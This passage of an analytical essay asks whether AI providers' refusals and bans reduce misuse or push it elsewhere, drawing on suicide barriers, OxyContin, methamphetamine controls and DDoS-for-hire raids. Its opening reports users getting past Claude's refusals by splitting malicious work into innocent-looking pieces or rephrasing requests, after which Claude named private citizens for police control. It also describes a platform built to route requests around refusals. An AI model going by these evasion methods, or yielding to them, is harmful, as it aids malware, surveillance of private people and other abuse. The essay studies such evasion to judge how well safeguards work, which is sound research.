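Providers' records have the same gap, since someone who stopped at the first refusal would probably not have become a case study. They do show in more detail how users persist. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when the developer broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. In another case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a Chinese police academy student, but after the student rephrased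 the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

The biology platform gives a hint about how less determined users respond to refusals. Its operator built the system for avoiding refusals because the researchers who used the platform were sensitive to them, and because paying customers who keep getting refusals may leave. Without the system, refusals might have led some of these researchers to stop using AI models or switch to another platform.

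### Why more bans can mean more or less misuse

The published cases look more serious over time. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, mostly to work faster on familiar tasks. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI saw no evidence that October that attackers were using its models to produce new kinds of attack. By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described. The techniques were still familiar, but one person could do work that used to take a team.

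This trend is believable because the models improved enormously in the meantime, but the reports are poor evidence of how fast misuse is growing. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. A separate Anthropic analysis of hacking covered 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so it probably underrepresents attackers who used Claude briefly or carefully.

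Careless people are also easier to identify. Three Iranian state-linked operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but then told Claude where they worked. A more careful group might never appear in a report. Payment details can help identify offenders, as with Grok's paying users, but not if the card or account is stolen.

Even a complete count of bans would not show whether misuse had risen or fallen. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service in one year and the company catches and bans 10% of them, or 100 people. If it bans 200 the next year, misuse may have doubled to 2,000 people with detection unchanged, or fallen to 800 people with detection improved to 25%. In either case, the company could cite the 200 bans to look responsible.

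Records of people returning after a ban have a similar problem. They give only a minimum, because the company has to recognise each person who returns. If 60 of 100 banned users come back and the company recognises a quarter of them, it will record only 15 returns. The ban will appear to have stopped the other 45, along with anyone who moved to a downloaded model.

It is slightly easier to judge how far a campaign had got before the ban. Anthropic described nine influence operations and rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale. Four were in the lowest two categories, three in the third and one in the fourth. In one operation, a French advertising company had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic says it stopped this operation before it could build an audience, which may be true, but the sites had been running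 since mid-2025 and most such campaigns never find much of an audience. Without similar campaigns that nobody banned to compare it with, there is no way to tell how much difference the ban made.

Sharing warnings could help measure displacement as well as reduce it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders often use several companies' models. The companies already exchange details that identify these offenders, so they could count how many users banned by one company start using another's service, or use it more, in the following month. The count would miss users who moved to stolen accounts, downloaded models, or new identities that nobody connected to the old ones. It would still be better than anything the companies appear to have published, since their reports describe individual cases of users returning or switching services but not how common these cases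 are.

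## What access controls have done in other fields

AI companies have published very little about how many excluded users go elsewhere. Researchers in public health, drug policy and policing have studied this question for decades, often using counts of deaths or attacks across a whole country instead of one service. Some controls reduced harm permanently, while others moved it elsewhere or worked for only a few weeks. The reasons for these differences matter more for AI than the average result.

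### Suicide and access to means

British homes used to run on coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. In 1963 the gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then switched to less toxic gas and later to natural gas, mainly for economic reasons, and by 1975 these deaths had almost disappeared. Suicides by other means rose only slightly, so the total fell by about a third, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. Improvements in emergency medicine and crisis support during those years would not explain why the fall came almost entirely in deaths from gas.

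Barriers at places where many people have died by suicide are a harder test of access controls, because other places remain open. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled before-and-after studies from eight countries and Hong Kong. The results below are for sites where authorities restricted access and took no other measures. A ratio of 1 means no change.

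| Deaths per year after the restriction, relative to before | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected sites | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

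Deaths at the protected sites fell by 91%, with no clear shift to other places, although the data cannot rule out a moderate one. The last row shows no detectable fall in suicides overall, but this is weak evidence against barriers. Such sites account for about 1% of all suicides in Australia, so even preventing every death there would change the national total by far too little for these studies to detect.

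Deaths by the same method are a better test of displacement. Before the restrictions, the studies recorded about 4.9 deaths a year at the average protected site and 21 a year by the same method in the wider area. If deaths at the site fell by 91% with no displacement, the wider figure would fall by about 21%, close to the 23% that Too and colleagues found. These figures come from partly different sets of studies, so the match may be partly luck.

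Earlier research had found more displacement. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* describes a pooled analysis of nine studies in which deaths fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% nearby, for a net fall of 28%. In one of the larger studies, deaths at nearby sites rose by 63% in the first years after a barrier went up. When the researchers looked again years later, the rise had become a 20% fall, and they attributed the early increase to media reports. Short studies can therefore overestimate displacement as well as underestimate it.

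None of these studies assigned barriers at random. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites this as a major reason for uncertainty but still reports large reductions at protected sites.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. This restriction was well targeted because patients who took the pill as intended could continue as before. By 2014, misuse had fallen by about 40%.

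The change happened across the United States at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare against. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states where more people had been misusing OxyContin, and where the change therefore mattered more, with states where fewer had. Before 2010, heroin deaths were at similar levels and followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards they rose much faster in the high-misuse states, and the gap was still growing in 2013.

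Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, a large effect given that the national rate in 2010 was about 1 per 100,000. The new pill could account for up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The pill had no net effect on overdose deaths, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled any fall in deaths from other opioids.

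A survey of 153 OxyContin users, which Alpert and colleagues cite, suggests that a minority of users could have caused this. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin, or about 23% of the sample. Suppose that out of 100 people who misused OxyContin, 40 stopped, and 23 of those 40 took up heroin. In the net-effect formula, the benefit would disappear if heroin was about 1.7 times as harmful as OxyContin (*m* = 40/23). The survey covered people in treatment, who were probably more dependent than most, so the true number of switchers may have been lower and the break-even *m* higher.

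Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, independently reached the same conclusion. They found that heroin deaths rose by one for each opioid death the new pill prevented, and that they grew faster where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the change.

Researchers disagree about whether restrictions caused the switch. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence mixed and cites research that dates the move to heroin to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise from 2007, but a gradual trend does not explain a sudden break in 2010 that was largest in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Their result held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely, and misuse of painkillers in general did not predict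 the rise in heroin deaths.

The data end in 2013, however. If some people never began misusing painkillers because the new pill was less attractive, that benefit would appear only later, so the long-run effect may have been better than the effect in the first three years.

*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found a similar pattern after states tightened prescription controls. Deaths from natural opioids fell, while deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose. This is weaker evidence of displacement, because states may have passed these laws when their drug problems were already getting worse.

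### Eighteen months without cheap methamphetamine

Alpert and colleagues distinguish between users who switch to another drug and producers who find another way to make the same one. Only Purdue made OxyContin, so the response had to come from users. With methamphetamine, it came mostly from producers.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Property and violent crime never fell substantially.

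A temporary effect can still be worth having. If hospital admissions halved and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over eighteen months, the crackdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Dobkin and Nicosia still call the result disappointing, in a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. They attribute the initial success to the small number of chemical suppliers, and doubt that governments could repeat it with drugs such as cocaine and heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

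States later restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a key ingredient of methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that these rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription and concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories. However, they found no effect on the drug's price, which suggests that supply did not fall much, possibly because production moved out of the state.

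Over the longer term, much methamphetamine production moved abroad. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that large operations in Mexico made the drug stronger, cheaper and easier to get, and that deaths rose. Ingredient controls were probably only part of the reason, since big producers also have lower costs. Fewer home laboratories means fewer fires and less toxic waste, but the number of laboratories was a poor guide to how much of the drug people used.

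### Police raids on DDoS-for-hire sites

The closest parallel to AI is a crime sold as an online service, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Police believe many of the customers are minors, and a common use is to knock an opponent out of an online game.

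In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers that booters tried to exploit to count attacks, and checked the results against the running totals that booters advertise. They modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, and matched these to police actions and other events. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar methods to study a much bigger police campaign that began in December 2022.

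| Event | Fall in recorded attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
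| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Because Collier and colleagues found the drops before looking for explanations, they may have matched some drops to the wrong event. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Webstresser was closed, for example, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but more than doubled in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used traffic records from network operators, also found a temporary fall after the December 2018 seizures.

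The 2022 raid shows that a control can seem much more effective when measured by use of the restricted services than by total harm. Police closed 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but they attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks fell by far less and soon recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived the raid, and new services appeared. The raid may not have caused all of the fall in attacks, since they often dip around Christmas. Two of the study's four datasets also show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no raid.

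By May 2023 the remaining operators were better prepared. All eleven booters that police closed that month returned, and the median time between buying a new web address and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two. Many of the less committed operators had already left the business, which may be why another raid achieved so little.

Some cheaper measures did surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the last advert. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly put off new customers. Vu and colleagues report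 that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

Booters were also vulnerable to losing payment services. After PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89% may have moved to another booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable, but most of these customers evidently did not want vDOS enough to learn a new way to pay for it.

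### How often crime moves

These cases are well known partly because their results were dramatic. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed a broader sample of evaluations, covering measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. Their review is the source of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's figures, which show displacement in 26% of checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of the totals, the amount of crime that moved nearby was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

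The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A check that found two displaced burglaries could count the same as one that found two hundred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. A study that looked for burglaries in the next street could also have missed a burglar who switched to fraud.

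Guerette and Bowers started with more than 200 evaluations, but only 102 made it possible to check for displacement, where blocked crime moves elsewhere. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which reviews research published up to March 2021, still reports that few evaluations focus on such effects. Later reviews have nevertheless found that crime moves in only a minority of cases, and a controlled trial designed to look for displacement supports this. The common assumption that offenders always find another way is therefore wrong for most of the crimes researchers have studied. But those crimes were largely tied to a place, and people give up more easily when they have to find another street than when they only have to open another website.

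### Urges that pass and wants that return

Restricting access to lethal means prevents suicides partly because a crisis often passes before the person finds another way. People dependent on opioids, by contrast, have cravings every day and therefore plenty of time to find a dealer. Methamphetamine makers had a lasting financial reason to look for new ingredients, and booter operators had the same reason to buy new web addresses.

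Some misuse of AI is impulsive, such as replying to a stranger's photo with a request for the AI to undress her. Limits would probably work fairly well against such misuse, but only if switching to another service takes longer than the urge lasts. A limit on one AI service gives people much less time to change their minds than a physical barrier does, because opening another chatbot takes seconds, while reaching another place can take an hour.

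Planned misuse looks more like the drug trade. The operator of the biology platform that Anthropic banned returned within days, and Alibaba quickly moved its copying to a second group of accounts. Both had customers or products that depended on access.

The British adverts suggest that people who have not started yet are easier to stop than those with a habit or a business. AI services could test this by showing a warning to a random selection of users when they first ask for something prohibited, then counting how many in each group try again, though they would still not see who went elsewhere.

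### How good the substitute is

Nothing equally common and dangerous replaced coal gas in British homes. But heroin, which dealers were already selling, was a close substitute for OxyContin. Evans and colleagues conclude that readily available substitutes can easily undo the benefits of making a drug harder to abuse.

Substitutes for a restricted AI model can improve within months, as when Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Restricting access to a model can therefore start out like the removal of coal gas and end up like the change to OxyContin, even if the restriction itself stays the same.

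A substitute can also be more dangerous than the original. Heroin varies in strength and no doctor supervises its use. Similarly, no company can refuse a request to a downloaded model or notice a pattern of abuse. The comparison has limits, because heroin kills many of its users, whereas a weaker open-weight model may help a criminal less than the gated one would have. So *m* can be above or below 1 for AI, and we can't tell which from the opioid studies. They do show that the harm from switching depends on how dangerous the substitute is, as well as how many people switch.

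### The skill and effort of switching

Most booter customers seem to have had little technical skill, which makes them easier to stop than someone who can build an attack tool. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites used a public proxy or VPN to hide the visitor's location, and three-quarters of the internet addresses that Vu and colleagues recorded visited only one of the seized sites. Automated requests for attacks kept arriving months after the raid, so some customers may not have noticed it.

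The same divide exists among people who make sexual deepfakes. Many could use Grok but would have to learn a lot to run an image model at home. Restrictions deter fewer people when a workaround is simple, however. When adult sites blocked certain American states, most of the viewing continued through VPNs.

One skilled person can make up for many other people's lack of skill. Booter services let unskilled people launch DDoS attacks, and a "nudify" app can let them use a downloadable image model. AI can also do some of the skilled work, as when Claude wrote much of the code that sent the biology platform's riskiest requests to other models. Lack of skill is therefore likely to prevent less harm as AI improves.

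Closing the services that make misuse easy could still help. Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a success in itself if DDoS attacks went from being a mass-market crime to one that only skilled people can commit. The booter raids suggest that authorities would have to keep closing such services, including the biggest. The closure of MrDeepfakes removed a leading site, but deepfake activity elsewhere did not collapse.

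### How much of the supply a control reaches

Gas suppliers changed the gas supplied to nearly every British home, and Purdue controlled every OxyContin pill. The 1995 crackdown worked at first because only a few companies supplied the ingredients. By contrast, police closed half of all booters, but the services they left open were responsible for most of the attacks.

Anthropic controls all access to its own models, but they are only a small part of the total supply of AI. A rule covering every American developer would reach more of that supply but still leave out Moonshot. The companies that rent out computing power may be a better place to apply a control, since few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Those companies could move out of reach, as some booter operators seem to have begun doing. In the first raid, 88% of the seized web addresses were registered in the United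 States, compared with 69% in the second, though the second figure covers only 13 addresses. Moving a large model to a foreign host would probably cost more than buying a new web address, but customers could rent from that host remotely.

### Supplies that do not run out

Controls on physical goods have an advantage over controls on software because physical goods get used up. Purdue stopped shipping the old OxyContin in August 2010, and as pharmacies sold their remaining stock, the old pill's share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4% in January 2011 to 0.6% in December. Methamphetamine producers needed new ingredients for every batch, so even a brief interruption in supply cut production.

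The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and withdraw the old version, as Purdue did. Old copies of an open-weight model keep working, and people can make more at almost no cost, so the supply does not run out. A raid on one download site does not create a shortage if people have already saved the file elsewhere.
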